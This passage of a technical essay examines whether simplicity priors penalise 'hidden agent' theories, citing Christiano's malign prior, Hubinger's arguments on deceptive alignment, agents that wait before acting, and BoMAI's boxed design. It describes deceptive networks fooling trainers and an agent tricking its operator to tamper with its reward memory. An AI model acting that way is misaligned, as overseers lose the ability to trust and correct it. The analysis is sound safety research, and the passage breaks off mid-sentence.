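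A language learned from data about people would probably have a short way to describe agents. Suppose that nine mechanisms out of every ten are ordinary, and that the tenth is a person whose behaviour is like the neighbour's. Language B needs one more bit than language A for each ordinary mechanism, but it describes the person in 71 bits instead of 124, so its description of all ten is 44 bits shorter. If the two languages start with equal weight, B will be about $2^{44}$ times more probable than A after ten mechanisms. This advantage is justified because the person really is there, but B also gives hidden agents shorter descriptions.

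People can at least test a learned language before relying on it. They could write the plain theory and the hidden-agent theory in that language, in Python and in a language based on physics, and compare the two lengths in each. If the hidden-agent theory is longer every time, the choice between these languages affects only the size of the penalty. If the ranking changes, as it did for the rain gauge, the shorter theory's advantage comes from the choice of language, and someone has to defend that choice on other grounds.

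## How many bits an agentic addition costs

Estimates of how many bits a hidden agent adds to a theory differ widely, even among people who agree on a reference language. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues expect elaborate agentic behaviour to take many more than ten bits. *Low Temperature Solomonoff Induction*, a post that asks whether a steeper penalty on length would make a predictor safer, supposes that turning a faithful model of the world into an agentic one might take only one bit. Neither figure was measured. The number of bits depends heavily on how much of the agent the theory already contains, and on whether the count covers one particular hidden agent or every possible one.

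### Paying only for what is new

A theory that already describes people doesn't have to explain planning again when it adds a hidden planner. The conditional description length of an agent $A$ given a theory $T$, written $L(A\mid T)$, is the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of $A$ when it can read $T$ for free. The chain rule relates this to the length of the two together:

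$$L(T,A)\approx L(T)+L(A\mid T).$$

Writing down $T$, followed by the program that produces $A$ from it, describes both, so the joint length can't be much more than $L(T) + L(A\mid T)$. The other half of the rule is that no joint description is much shorter than this sum. With a prior of $2^{-L}$, the odds of the hidden-agent theory to the plain theory are therefore about $2^{-L(A\mid T)}$, which doesn't include the agent's length on its own, $L(A)$.

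The error in the approximation can grow with the logarithm of the lengths. For a billion-bit theory, the error could be around 30 bits, more than the ten bits in section 3.7.6. A system that writes each theory in a fixed code and counts the bits avoids this error, because it uses the written length instead of the shortest possible one.

The chain rule also limits how much an agent can shorten a theory. Anyone who has a joint description of $T$ and $A$ can discard $A$ and keep $T$, so the joint description can't be more than a few bits shorter than the shortest description of $T$. An agent can shorten a theory substantially only by replacing part of it, as the neighbour replaced the table of 64 entries.

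### An itemised count

Suppose a theory of life on one street has 1,024 variables and about a million concepts, including planning and how people respond to instrument readings. The hidden agent will start altering the rain gauge in a future week to keep a hedge green. In the table below, the figures of 300, 5,000 and 200 bits are assumptions, and the others follow from the assumed numbers of concepts, variables and possible weeks (1,024).

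| Part of the agent | Bits from scratch | Bits given the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Planning procedure | 300 | 20 |
| How people respond to readings | 5,000 | 20 |
| Goal: a green hedge | 200 | 20 |
| Three variables it watches | 30 | 30 |
| The variable it alters | 10 | 10 |
| The week in which it starts | 10 | 10 |
| A plan for escaping notice | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 5,550 | 110 |

The plan adds no bits because the planner works it out when it runs. Evan Hubinger makes the same point about trained networks in the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*. A deceptive network has to compute more than an honest one, but its code need not be longer, since it can use its model of the world to work out what its trainers want.

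Reusing the theory's concepts removes 98% of the agent's description length. The remaining 110 bits still divide the prior by about $10^{33}$. Nearly half of these bits specify what the agent watches, what it alters and when it starts. The theory can supply the variables, but choosing among them takes bits. A larger theory adds little to the total, because doubling the number of concepts adds only one bit to each pointer to a concept.

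The total falls much further if the theory already includes this neighbour, the hedge and the neighbour's wish to keep it green. The theory then needs only a new arrow from the neighbour to the gauge, and no extra bits to describe an agent. In Lam and Bacchus's coding scheme, naming the extra cause takes 10 bits. If the gauge previously had one true-or-false cause, its table grows from two 8-bit probabilities to four, which takes another 16 bits. Together, these 26 bits divide the prior by about 67 million.

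All this assumes that the theory's description of people can be reused for a hidden agent. A theory might predict what shoppers buy from a table of their habits, without any general procedure for turning goals into actions. Adding a hidden agent to that theory would mean specifying a planner too, which takes the 300 bits.

### How short a pointer can be

The table's second column relies on pointers, which are short references to something the theory describes elsewhere. Carlsmith's *Simplicity arguments for scheming* examines the same idea for goals inside trained networks. A capable network needs concepts such as honesty and reward whatever its goal is, so only the extra bits needed to pursue a concept it already has should count. If a network with a trillion parameters devotes 1% of them to 10,000 such concepts, each concept takes about a million parameters. But a pointer to a concept would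 need no more than 50 bits on average even if the network had $2^{50}$ concepts, because each could have its own 50-bit label.

There is also a lower limit on how many bits most goals need. By Kraft's inequality, a prefix-free code has room for at most two one-bit codewords, or 1,024 ten-bit ones. If there are about a million possible goals, at most an eighth of them can have pointers of 17 bits or fewer. An agent might therefore add only one bit if the language reserves a one-bit codeword for its goal, but most agents would add more.

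A one-bit penalty would give very little protection against the hidden-agent theory. That theory would have half the plain theory's weight, or a third of their combined weight, and *Low Temperature Solomonoff Induction* treats even a weight of an eighth as a problem.

Carlsmith doubts that anyone should rely heavily on the picture of a goal slot that points into a database of concepts. In one version, "pleasure" is the 15th entry and *wabi-sabi*, a Japanese ideal of imperfect beauty, is the 125,355th, so their positions take 4 and 17 binary digits to write. But this assumes that concepts that are harder to represent are also harder to point to, and "go for that" may be equally short for both.

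Carlsmith also suggests that a pointer may not be enough, because a network that hides its goals has to reason about when to cooperate, and this reasoning might require its own parameters. If the same is true of agents in theories, the zero in the last row of the table is too low.

### Agents that know their surroundings

An agent that has to fool people for years needs to know a lot about them. The more of this knowledge the theory already contains, the more $L(A)$ overstates what the agent adds. In *The Algorithmic Regulator*, Ruffini (2025) tries to show that anything that successfully controls part of its world must share information with that part.

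Ruffini treats a world $W$ and a regulator $R$ as two programs that exchange signals for a fixed number of steps. For example, the regulator could be a thermostat that keeps the world's output, a room's temperature, in a narrow band, which makes the output easy to describe. Let $a$ be the description length of the output with the regulator on, and $b$ its description length with a regulator that does nothing. The gap $\Delta=b-a$ measures how well the regulator works.

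The information that $W$ and $R$ share is $M(W\!:\!R)=L(W)+L(R)-L(W,R)$, which is the number of bits saved by describing them together. Ruffini proves that the posterior probability of any particular pair, given the output $x$ with the regulator on, satisfies

$$P(W,R\mid x)\le C\times 2^{\,M(W:R)-\Delta},$$

where $C$ depends only on the reference language. The proof is short. By Bayes' rule, the pair's posterior is roughly $2^{\,a-L(W,R)}$, and $L(W,R)$ equals $L(W)+L(R)-M(W\!:\!R)$. Running the world without the regulator produces an output of length $b$, so $L(W)$ must be at least about $b$. Substituting this gives the bound.

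For a given gap, each missing bit of shared information halves the upper limit on that pair's probability. Ruffini concludes that a regulator with a large gap very probably carries information about its world. If so, someone who already had the theory of the world could describe the regulator in about $\Delta$ fewer bits.

But the bound applies to one pair at a time. Consider a radio that plays $N$ bits of random static unless something holds down its mute button, and a brick resting on the button. The gap is about $N$ bits, yet the brick shares almost no information with the radio. The theorem makes this pair very improbable because its description has to include the static. But there are $2^N$ possible patterns of static, each with its own radio, and the total probability of all these pairs doesn't shrink as $N$ grows. A larger gap therefore doesn't make regulators that share little information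 with what they regulate less likely as a class.

Ruffini gives a similar example, in which a world goes quiet after receiving a particular signal, and accepts that a single run can't prove that information is shared. The paper still states that the probability of low shared information falls exponentially as the gap grows. This relies on a claim in its appendix that all the programs $k$ bits longer than the shortest one have a combined posterior of at most about $2^{-k}$. That bound is correct for each such program but doesn't follow for all of them together, because the appendix's upper limit on the number of these programs doubles with each extra bit, which cancels the halving of their individual weights.

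How much information a regulator needs depends on its task. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves that an agent which performs near-optimally on average across a suitable family of prediction tasks must keep an internal state that distinguishes situations with different futures. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) studies a regulator whose correct response depends on something as unpredictable as a coin toss. Without information about the toss, that regulator will be right only half the time. A regulator needs no such information if one response works in every case, as the brick's does.

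A hidden agent that only jams the gauge is like the brick. It knows little, so the theory's concepts do little to shorten its description, but that description is already short. An agent that adjusts its tampering to the weather and to the owner's suspicions needs detailed knowledge of both. Describing it from scratch might take thousands of bits, most of which a good theory of the street would already contain.

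### One agent or all of them

The radios show that individually improbable theories can have considerable weight together. Let $N(k)$ be the number of different $k$-bit additions that put a hidden agent into a theory without changing how well it fits the data. Their joint weight, relative to the plain theory, is

$$S=\sum_k N(k)\,2^{-k}.$$

One ten-bit addition gives $S=1/1{,}024$, or 0.1%. Three hundred of them give 29%. A million more additions of 30 bits each would contribute only 0.1 percentage points.

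The plain theory has variants too, such as one with a bird that sometimes perches near the gauge, or one with a crack in the gauge that has not yet leaked. If 600 harmless ten-bit additions like these also fit the data, the plain theory and its variants together have 1.59 times the weight of the plain theory alone. The 300 agents then have 16% of the total weight, compared with 23% if we ignore the harmless variants. Some changes, such as measuring rain in inches instead of millimetres, can be made to both kinds of theory. These multiply both weights by the same factor, so the odds don't change.

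Prefix-free coding limits how much all the additions can weigh. The theory has to indicate where it ends, and if the codeword for "nothing more" takes $e$ bits, Kraft's inequality gives

$$\text{weight of all additions}\le (2^{e}-1)\times\text{weight of the plain theory}.$$

With a one-bit ending, all the additions together, agentic and harmless, can't outweigh the plain theory, and 1,024 ten-bit additions would fill all the available room. With a ten-bit ending, the additions could have up to 1,023 times the plain theory's weight. The limit is therefore reassuring only when the ending is short.

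*K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead* proposes measuring simplicity by this kind of sum instead of by the shortest program. Under this measure, 256 programs of equal length that compute the same function count as much as one program that is eight bits shorter. The post's reason is that many choices in a program are arbitrary. For example, a program that draws a room must put the origin of its coordinates somewhere, but that choice doesn't make the room more complicated.

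By this measure, 300 ten-bit agents are together equivalent to one addition of about 1.8 bits. Estimates of ten bits and of one to two bits for a hidden agent could therefore both be right, if the first is for a particular agent and the second is for any agent at all.

The same calculation greatly reduces the 110-bit penalty for the agent on the street. Seventy of those bits select its goal, the variables it watches, the variable it alters and the week it starts. If every other selection would also give a hidden agent that fits the data so far, there are $2^{70}$ such agents. Together they have $2^{-40}$ of the plain theory's weight, or about one part in a trillion. The penalty for the whole class is then only the 40 bits that point to planning and to people's responses.

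Not every selection would work, though. If only one goal in a thousand gives an agent a reason to interfere with anything, the class needs another ten bits. Only agents that alter the gauge and start by next week matter to whether it will read correctly then. If the start must be exactly next week, 20 more bits count, for a total of 70. Agents with different goals may also push the reading in opposite directions, so their effects on a weighted average can partly cancel.

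Hubinger's talk uses a shortcut to compare classes. It divides a network into a world model, a procedure for pursuing goals and a goal, assumes that the first two are the same in every class, and compares the simplest goal in each. Hubinger says that under a simplicity prior, the simplest member usually approximates the whole class well. In the street example, using the simplest member would give 110 bits instead of 40.

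The approximation works better if a theory can leave choices to chance. "There is a planner here, with a random goal, a random target and a random starting week" is a single theory that takes only the 40 bits for the two pointers, plus a few to specify that the rest is random. It has about the same weight as all the specific agents together.

A theorem gives a similar result for programs with identical output. As Ruffini explains, if $2^r$ programs of at most $L$ bits all produce the same string, that string has a description of about $L-r$ bits, plus a small overhead. There are only about $2^L$ programs that short, so at most about $2^{L-r}$ different strings can have $2^r$ programs each. A program can list those strings in the order it finds them, and about $L-r$ bits are then enough to specify a string by its position in the list.

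*Low Temperature Solomonoff Induction* describes a related trick for laws of physics that contain arbitrary settings. If 10% of the settings give the same predictions, a program can try every setting and sort the results by how often each occurs. At most ten results can be that common, so specifying the right one takes about four bits, no matter how many bits it would take to specify the settings themselves. This requires an enormous amount of computation, but the universal prior doesn't depend on how long a program runs.

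Neither method merges hidden agents with different goals, because their theories make different predictions once the agents act.

### What would settle the number

In his talk, Hubinger treats the size of a similar gap, between deceptive and honest networks, as unknown. If it is 10 bits in favour of deception, something as simple as combining several networks might overcome it. If it is 10,000 bits, developers might have to fundamentally change how they train networks.

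Researchers could approximate $L(A\mid T)$ for an agent inside a theory by taking a causal theory that a system had learned, writing a hidden agent into it as briefly as they could, and counting the extra bits in the system's own code. Several teams should try, because each attempt gives only an upper limit on the shortest length. The researchers would also need a comparison, such as adding a leaking pipe with as many causes and effects as the agent. The difference in bits would show how much of the length came from agency rather than from adding any detailed mechanism.

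When a system has no explicit code for its theories, Ruffini suggests estimating their description length with a compressor, such as gzip or one based on a language model. The same compressor has to handle every file. Even then, it gives only upper limits on description length, so the difference between two results can be larger or smaller than the true difference.

Estimating the weight of the whole class of agentic additions requires a different experiment. If the code is prefix-free, researchers can feed coin flips into its decoder until the flips produce a complete addition to the theory. Over many runs, each addition turns up about as often as its prior weight implies. The researchers would then discard the additions that fit the data worse than the plain theory and calculate the share of the rest that contain an agent. That share estimates the weight of hidden agents among all theories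 built on the plain one, including its harmless variants.

If a million usable draws contained no agents, the researchers could be 95% confident that the share containing agents was below three in a million. Confirming a share as small as $2^{-40}$ would take trillions of draws. The researchers would also have to recognise the agents, which is harder when a theory describes fifty ordinary-looking mechanisms that together amount to a planner than when it uses the word "planner". Christiano's simple universes wouldn't turn up in the draws, because they are separate theories and not additions to the plain one.

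## Whether observations count against a hidden agent

The length of a hidden-agent theory determines only its prior odds. The double penalty in section 3.7.6 also assumes that the theory will predict the data worse than the plain theory does. Whether it does depends on when the two theories' predictions start to differ.

### An agent that disturbs the predictions

In the earlier example, adding an agent lowered the theory's log-likelihood by 0.01 bits per observation, which reduced its odds about a thousandfold over 1,000 observations. A loss of 0.01 bits is barely noticeable in a single observation. For example, if it rains on half of all days, a theory that puts the chance of rain at 56% loses about that much per day on average, compared with one that puts it at 50%.

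The evidence is also noisy. In this example, each rainy day favours the worse theory by 0.16 bits and each dry day counts against it by 0.18 bits. After 100 days, the worse theory's expected loss is one bit, but chance typically moves the total by nearly two bits, so the data could easily favour that theory. After 10,000 days, the expected loss is about 100 bits, and chance typically moves the total by only about 17.

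Evidence like this mainly lowers the probability of hidden agents that would leave detectable traces. Suppose 99% of the initial weight on hidden agents belongs to theories that lose 0.01 bits per observation relative to the plain theory, and 1% belongs to theories that make exactly the same predictions as the plain theory. After 1,000 observations, the total weight on hidden agents has fallen by a factor of about 90, and more than 90% of what remains is on the theories that match the plain theory's predictions. Further data will therefore hardly reduce the total.

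### An agent that waits

Now suppose the hidden-agent theory predicts that the neighbour will leave the rain gauge alone until some later day. Until then, the odds stay at their prior value, even after a million correct readings. If nobody is tampering, the data will refute the theory when the predicted tampering fails to appear, but by then people may have acted on its forecast.

The theory must also specify the later day. By the usual limit, given in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* (Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber, 2007), a number $n$ has a description of at most about $2\log_2 n$ bits, so day 1,000 needs at most about 20 bits and day 1,000,000 at most about 40. A few late days, such as day $2^{20}$, have much shorter descriptions, but these days become rarer as time goes on because there are fewer than $2^k$ descriptions shorter than $k$ bits.

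Each theory names the day on which its hidden agent starts to act, so each quiet day rules out one theory. Quiet days therefore count against the group as a whole, but more and more slowly. For example, a code could give day $n$ the weight $1/(n(n+1))$, which corresponds to about $2\log_2 n$ bits. These weights add up to 1, and the weights of all the days after day $n$ add up to $1/(n+1)$. After 1,000 quiet days, the group has lost about ten bits. It doesn't lose another ten until day 1,000,000, more than 2,700 years after the start.

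*Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* applies similar reasoning to agents in simple universes. Its author expects such agents to intervene at pivotal moments, which have short descriptions and must therefore become infrequent. A predictor should eventually learn that no intervention is coming. But description lengths grow so slowly that the possibility of intervention could affect its predictions for many years, especially around important decisions. In an earlier comment quoted in the post, Wei Dai thought the weight of these theories need not fall at all, because a civilisation could stop each simulation after intervening and use the computing power to start another from the untouched history. The author replies that a complete theory still needs bits to specify the moment of intervention.

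However, a theory with an agent doesn't need to specify a date. The neighbour could wait for the first dry week when the owner is abroad. Describing that condition takes some bits, but quiet days when it doesn't hold provide no evidence. If the neighbour can work out when tampering would serve their aims, the theory may not need to describe the condition either. As with Christiano's civilisation, the 2026 requirement that future mechanisms must already have operated in the past doesn't rule out this theory, because the neighbour follows the same rule throughout.

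### A limit on the total loss

Two commenters on the same post disagreed about whether known limits on prediction errors rule out agents like this. One used those limits to defend a version of Solomonoff's method that considers only programs below a certain length and running time. The other replied that an agent with goals "can wait as long as it wants" before making a false prediction, and offered to pay perhaps $400 for a post showing otherwise.

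The limit in question is the one that Sterkenburg proves for mixtures, and it takes only a few lines to derive. Let $\xi$ be a mixture that gives each theory $\nu$ a starting weight $w_\nu$, and let $\mu$ be the true theory, with weight $w$. The mixture's probability for a sequence of observations $x$ is a sum of terms, none of them negative, so it is at least as large as the true theory's term:

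$$\xi(x)=\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(x)\;\ge\; w\,\mu(x).$$

Taking logarithms and changing signs gives

$$-\log_2 \xi(x)\;\le\;-\log_2\mu(x)+\log_2\frac1w.$$

The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its observations, each given the ones before it, so the two negative logarithms are the total log losses of the mixture and the true theory. The mixture's total loss exceeds the true theory's by at most $\log_2(1/w)$ bits, however long the sequence is.

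Suppose the limit is 20 bits and the true theory always predicts the next observation with certainty. The mixture can then give the actual outcome a probability of one half or less at most 20 times, and 1/1,000 or less at most twice. For yes-or-no predictions, Hutter proves in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* that Solomonoff's method makes finitely many errors if a predictor that knows the true computable distribution does.

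A finite total loss can still include one error that matters, because the limit doesn't determine when the loss occurs. Chernov and colleagues point out that the universal prior is too general to allow useful statements about its accuracy at any particular moment. For simpler problems, such as estimating a fixed probability from $n$ independent trials, the typical error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$.

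Suppose a mixture gives 90% of its weight to a hidden-agent theory and 10% to the true, plain theory, so it can lose at most 3.3 bits more than the plain theory in total. Both theories predict the first 10,000 observations perfectly. The plain theory then gives a 100% chance that a dam will fail and the hidden-agent theory gives 0%, so the mixture gives 10%. When the dam fails, the mixture loses all 3.3 bits on that one forecast. Its average loss over the 10,001 forecasts is only 0.0003 bits, and a test on the first 10,000 would have found nothing wrong.

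The second commenter was therefore right that the limit doesn't exclude an agent that waits. If the plain theory instead had 1,024 times the weight of its rival, the mixture would put the chance of failure at 99.9% and lose about 0.0014 bits. The loss would be small entirely because of the prior, since the limit only converts the true theory's starting weight into bits.

Chernov and colleagues also derive a limit on the loss still to come after a predictor using the universal prior has seen $t$ observations $x$. Up to a constant, it is

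$$L(\mu\mid x)+L(t),$$

where $L(\mu\mid x)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the true theory to someone who already has the data. In their example, the data are endless copies of one complicated colour picture, 512 by 512 pixels. The original limit allows a loss of about 6.3 million bits, the length of the picture's description. After the first copy, the new limit allows only a constant.

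The second term, $L(t)$, is the number of bits needed to specify the moment from which we count the remaining loss. After a million observations it could be as high as 40 bits, which would allow four forecasts that each give the truth a probability of 1/1,000. The limit therefore leaves room for a serious error even when the data completely identify the true theory.

Adding up losses also makes sense only if people can recover from each one. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* notes that most learning algorithms with formal guarantees assume that every loss is recoverable. It proposes treating each round's payoff as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round and multiplying these chances. If 999 rounds are perfectly safe and one has a 10% chance of ending well, the average payoff is 99.9%, but the chance of getting through every round is 10%.

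The limit also covers only predictions that someone later checks. If a hidden-agent theory falsely predicts that a vaccine trial will kill people, and the organisers cancel the trial, no observation contradicts the prediction. The theory keeps its weight and can block the next trial too.

### When no theory in the class is true

So far, the mixture has included the true theory, an assumption called realisability. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues state this as Requirement 3.11, that the class of theories must contain at least one correct causal model. A model is correct if conditioning the prior on it gives the true probabilities. They support the requirement with the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a computer program can carry out any step-by-step calculation, and so can express every known scientific model.

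An exact theory of the world, however, would also have to describe the predictor, because the world includes the predictor. *Embedded Agency* argues that modelling the world in every detail would require a self-model as large as the whole agent, and that an agent "can't fit inside its own head". Predictions can also change the events they predict. In one of the paper's examples, someone is mapping the final route of an unfinished road, but the builders will look at the map and then build the road somewhere else, so any route the map shows will be wrong.

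Adding the predictor to its own list of theories doesn't solve the problem. Meulemans and colleagues show why with two agents that predict each other. The first agent's best policy may be missing from the list of policies that the second considers. Adding it changes the second agent's beliefs and may change its best policy, which may then be missing from the first agent's list. Adding that policy can change the first agent's policy again. The lists avoid this loop only if they already contain the behaviour of agents that use them.

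Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove that a similar problem affects a version of AIXI that uses the universal prior to jointly predict its own actions and observations. Meulemans and colleagues explain that this agent's behaviour is too hard to compute for any theory in its class to describe, and that the agent fails to learn from some sequences of actions and observations.

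Meulemans and colleagues offer two solutions. One uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will probably output, including programs that consult the same device. The other is their Reflective Universal Inductor, a predictor that can reason consistently about worlds containing programs that use it. They prove that such a predictor exists mathematically, so a complete list is possible in principle, but a real computer would have to approximate the predictor.

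Scientist AI avoids part of the difficulty because, in its theories, a predictor's released answers must not affect the data used to train that predictor. But Bengio and colleagues allow later training sets to include the observed consequences of earlier predictions. A correct theory of those data would have to account for the old predictor. If that predictor was a network with a billion 16-bit weights, copying it into the theory would take 16 billion bits, so a practical theory would describe it only roughly.

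In practice, then, the theories being compared are approximations. The limit on the mixture's loss still holds relative to every theory in the mixture, as *Embedded Agency* notes, so the mixture does nearly as well as the best approximation. But the best approximation may keep making errors. If it loses 0.01 bits a day, it loses 3.65 bits a year, and its total loss grows without bound.

Other guarantees may fail altogether. According to *Embedded Agency*, the posterior can oscillate forever, probabilities may be badly calibrated, and estimates of hidden variables and causal structure may be wrong. The last problem is relevant here because a hidden agent is a hidden variable with a place in the causal structure.

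Suppose a coin is fair, but the only two theories available put its probability of heads at one third and two thirds. Each head doubles the odds in favour of the two-thirds theory, and each tail halves them. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails will typically differ by about 100, so the odds will be around $2^{100}$ to 1 in favour of one theory or the other. The predictor is then practically certain of a false theory, and after enough further tosses it will be just as certain of the other.

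Errors in a plain theory can also make a hidden agent look real. Suppose nobody touches the rain gauge, but water evaporates from it on hot, windy days, and the plain theory leaves this out. The neighbour's hedge is dry on the same days, so a theory in which the neighbour lowers the readings to get the hedge watered predicts many of the low readings. If adding the neighbour takes 50 bits but shortens the description of the readings by 0.05 bits a day, this theory overtakes the plain one after 1,000 days. After 2,000 days, it is $2^{50}$ times more probable.

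A theory that includes evaporation would correct the mistake. If it takes 30 extra bits and saves 0.06 bits a day, it is $2^{40}$ times more probable than the neighbour theory after 2,000 days. But a real system that can express this theory still has to find it and work out its predictions before giving it that weight.

### Data that could separate the theories

An experiment can distinguish two theories that ordinary records barely separate. In the example above, a day of ordinary records favours evaporation over the neighbour by only 0.01 bits on average. The owner could instead water the hedge by hand on hot, windy days, which removes the neighbour's motive but doesn't stop evaporation. If the evaporation theory correctly gives a 60% chance of a low reading on those days, and the neighbour theory gives 10%, each such day provides about 1.1 bits of evidence on average, roughly 100 times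 as much as a day of ordinary records.

To test for a neighbour who waits for an opportunity, the owner has to create one. The owner could pretend to go abroad during a dry week and hide a second gauge nearby. If the theory gives a 90% chance of tampering on such an occasion, a correct reading divides its odds by ten. Fifteen correct readings would provide about 50 bits of evidence against it, as many as the neighbour's whole description takes. But if the theory says the neighbour would recognise the trick, it also predicts correct readings, and the trials leave its odds unchanged.

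Under Requirement 3.16 of the 2026 paper, the data must eventually reveal everything that observable variables could reveal about the correct theory, though the requirement sets no deadline. Bengio and colleagues say that nobody can observe intentions directly, but a neighbour with a plan may still leave observable traces before touching the gauge, such as a copied garden key or footprints beside the fence. Failing to find such traces can count against a theory that predicts them, even if that theory predicts the same rain readings as the plain theory.

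The inhabitants of Christiano's simple universes need not leave such traces, because in the theory that posits them, they choose all the data the predictor sees.

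## Whether a different prior, or more cautious use of it, removes the danger

While a hidden agent waits, the data don't change the odds between theories with and without it, so any protection has to come from the prior or from how a system uses the theories that fit. Researchers have considered making the prior steeper, penalising computation as well as length, acting only on what all plausible theories allow, and removing the bits that locate the observer.

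### A steeper prior

The usual prior halves a theory's weight for every extra bit. A steeper one gives a theory of $L$ bits a weight proportional to

$$2^{-L/T},$$

where $T$, the temperature, is below 1. At $T=1$ this is the usual prior. At $T=1/10$ each bit counts as ten, so a hidden-agent theory that is only one bit longer than the plain theory starts out $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times less probable. Even the lowest estimate of an agent's length would then give as much protection as the ten bits in section 3.7.6.

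A low temperature also helps when there are many possible agents. If there are 300 possible agents and adding any one of them takes ten bits, the 300 resulting theories together have 29% of the plain theory's weight at $T=1$ and about $2\times10^{-28}$ of it at $T=1/10$.

The post on low-temperature Solomonoff induction considers this idea but argues against it. One objection is that weights then depend on how we group programs. Suppose a theory of physics contains an arbitrary choice, such as which direction along an axis counts as positive, and both settings give the same predictions. We can treat it as one theory of $L$ bits or as two programs of $L+1$ bits each. At $T=1$ the total weight is the same either way. At $T=1/10$ the two programs together have only 1/512 of the single theory's weight, and ten such choices would reduce the weight by a factor of $2^{90}$. Real physical laws have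 many such equivalent forms, so a low-temperature prior can penalise them heavily for a detail of notation.

Complex truths also take more data to learn. In the rain gauge example, a theory that includes evaporation is 30 bits longer than the plain theory and saves 0.06 bits a day, so it makes up the difference after 500 days. At $T=1/10$, it needs 5,000 days, or nearly 14 years.

The post's other main objection concerns calibration. Suppose two theories fit the data equally well, but an action is certain to cause harm under one and safe under the other. If the theory under which it is safe is one bit shorter, the probability of harm is 1/3 at $T=1$ but only about 0.1% at $T=1/10$. A safety check that blocks actions with more than a 1% risk would allow the action at $T=1/10$ because of a one-bit difference that might reflect only the choice of language.

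A low temperature magnifies the effect of every difference in length, including those that favour hidden agents. In the invented figures for Christiano's simple universes, the rival hidden-agent theory was 140 bits shorter than the plain theory, so at $T=1/10$ its advantage grows from $2^{140}$ to $2^{1400}$. Lowering the temperature therefore helps only if hidden-agent theories are longer, which is in dispute.

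### A penalty on computation

Whole civilisations can develop inside a short program at no cost in bits because the universal prior ignores running time. A speed prior doesn't. In Jürgen Schmidhuber's version, a program of $L$ bits that runs for $t$ steps has a weight of roughly

$$\frac{2^{-L}}{t}=2^{-(L+\log_2 t)},$$

so doubling the running time has the same effect as adding one bit.

This penalty is too mild to change the comparison much. If the rival universe takes a thousand times as many steps as ours, it loses only ten bits. It would have to take about $10^{42}$ times as many steps to lose its 140-bit lead.

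A theory with no added agent also takes a lot of computation. If it starts from the Big Bang, it has to work through 13.8 billion years of history before it reaches the first camera. Quantum mechanics adds even more. The obvious way to simulate 300 quantum bits exactly is to keep track of $2^{300}$ numbers, so a speed prior would add about 300 bits to a theory in which a quantum computer of that size works. The post on low temperatures argues that if such machines are possible, our universe does far more computation than its visible appearance requires. Nothing we can observe suggests that its laws are more complex in order to save computation.

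A harsher penalty, such as one bit for every thousand steps, would remove nearly all the weight from complete universes of either kind. Approximate theories would then dominate, and their errors can make a hidden agent look real, as evaporation did with the rain gauge. Christiano has also pointed out that simulated aliens could turn a simple but slow model of the world into a fast approximation. Their universe would have to run long enough for them to evolve, but only once, while a good shortcut would save time on every later prediction.

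In Scientist AI, the penalty on computation comes from the limits of the inference network, not from the prior (section 3.5.3 of the 2025 paper). But according to the preceding section, the system's answers will converge to the exact Bayesian probabilities as computing power grows. If so, the network's errors on difficult theories will shrink, and so will the penalty on theories with clever planners, which would make this protection weakest in the most powerful systems.

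### Penalising memory at the right moment

A penalty might work better if it applied only to computation that a dangerous theory needs and a harmless one doesn't. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, design such a penalty for an agent called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). BoMAI exchanges text with a human operator in a sealed room and tries to maximise its reward during the current episode. Opening the door ends the episode, so nothing BoMAI causes outside the room can affect the reward it is trying to maximise.

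BoMAI still has to learn where its rewards come from. One theory is that the reward is the number the operator enters, and another is that it is the number that ends up in the computer's memory. The two theories make the same predictions as long as nobody tampers with the memory, so only the prior can favor one over the other, as with a hidden agent that waits. If BoMAI believes the second theory, it has a reason to trick the operator into starting a process outside that later changes the stored number.

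In this design, a theory can use unlimited memory between episodes but only a fixed number of memory cells, $\ell$, during one. The prior is proportional to $\beta^{\ell}$, where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. A theory in which outside events affect the current rewards must track the outside world during the episode, which should take extra cells. If $\beta$ is 1/1,000, five extra cells divide the theory's prior weight by $10^{15}$. A theory that describes the real physics accurately mostly avoids this penalty, because no information leaves the sealed room during an episode and the theory can update the rest of the world afterwards.

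Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability that BoMAI's leading theory is benign from some episode onwards approaches 1 as $\beta$ approaches 0. A theory is benign if its current rewards don't depend on outside events caused by BoMAI's actions in the same episode. They first choose $\beta$ small enough that the true theory has more than $c$ times the combined prior weight of all the theories that use more memory. The probability that the data keep overturning that lead forever is then at most $1/c$.

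The rest of the proof assumes that every dangerous theory with sufficiently accurate predictions needs more memory than the true theory. As evidence, the paper reports that among the better agents on a public leaderboard of simulated tasks, memory use increased with the size of the environment. That is weak support for a claim about ideal theories of the whole world.

The prior changed twice before publication. The first draft based it on the description length of the machine that simulates the world. Christiano objected that this led to very strange behaviour over any finite time, so Cohen switched to counting the machine's internal states, which the memory penalty later replaced. Cohen had offered prizes for comments on the draft and gave the largest, $120, to Wei Dai for a comment about the short description length of simulated aliens who predict accurately.

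The final version may not deal with those aliens. They could do all their planning between episodes, when memory use isn't penalized, and leave behind a model of the room no larger than the one in a theory without aliens. The theory that includes them would then avoid the penalty, and the assumption would be false.

Nobody could run BoMAI as described, since it would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives to it. The theorem also doesn't establish how many episodes pass before the leading theory becomes benign. Christiano's main practical complaint was that the operator would get answers that look good to a human but may not be good.

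### Acting on the most worrying plausible theory

Averaging over theories can make a real risk look negligible if a heavily weighted theory wrongly rules it out. In an earlier example, the plain theory gave a 5% chance of disaster and a rival that was six bits shorter gave 0%, which brought the average below 0.08%. A system that instead used the highest estimate from any plausible theory would still put the risk at 5%.

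*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* gives conditions under which this is safe. We rank the theories by posterior probability and shortlist each one whose probability is at least $\alpha$ times the total for itself and everything above it. Let $w$ be the prior probability of the true theory and $\delta$ the chance of failure we are willing to accept. If $\alpha<\delta w$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

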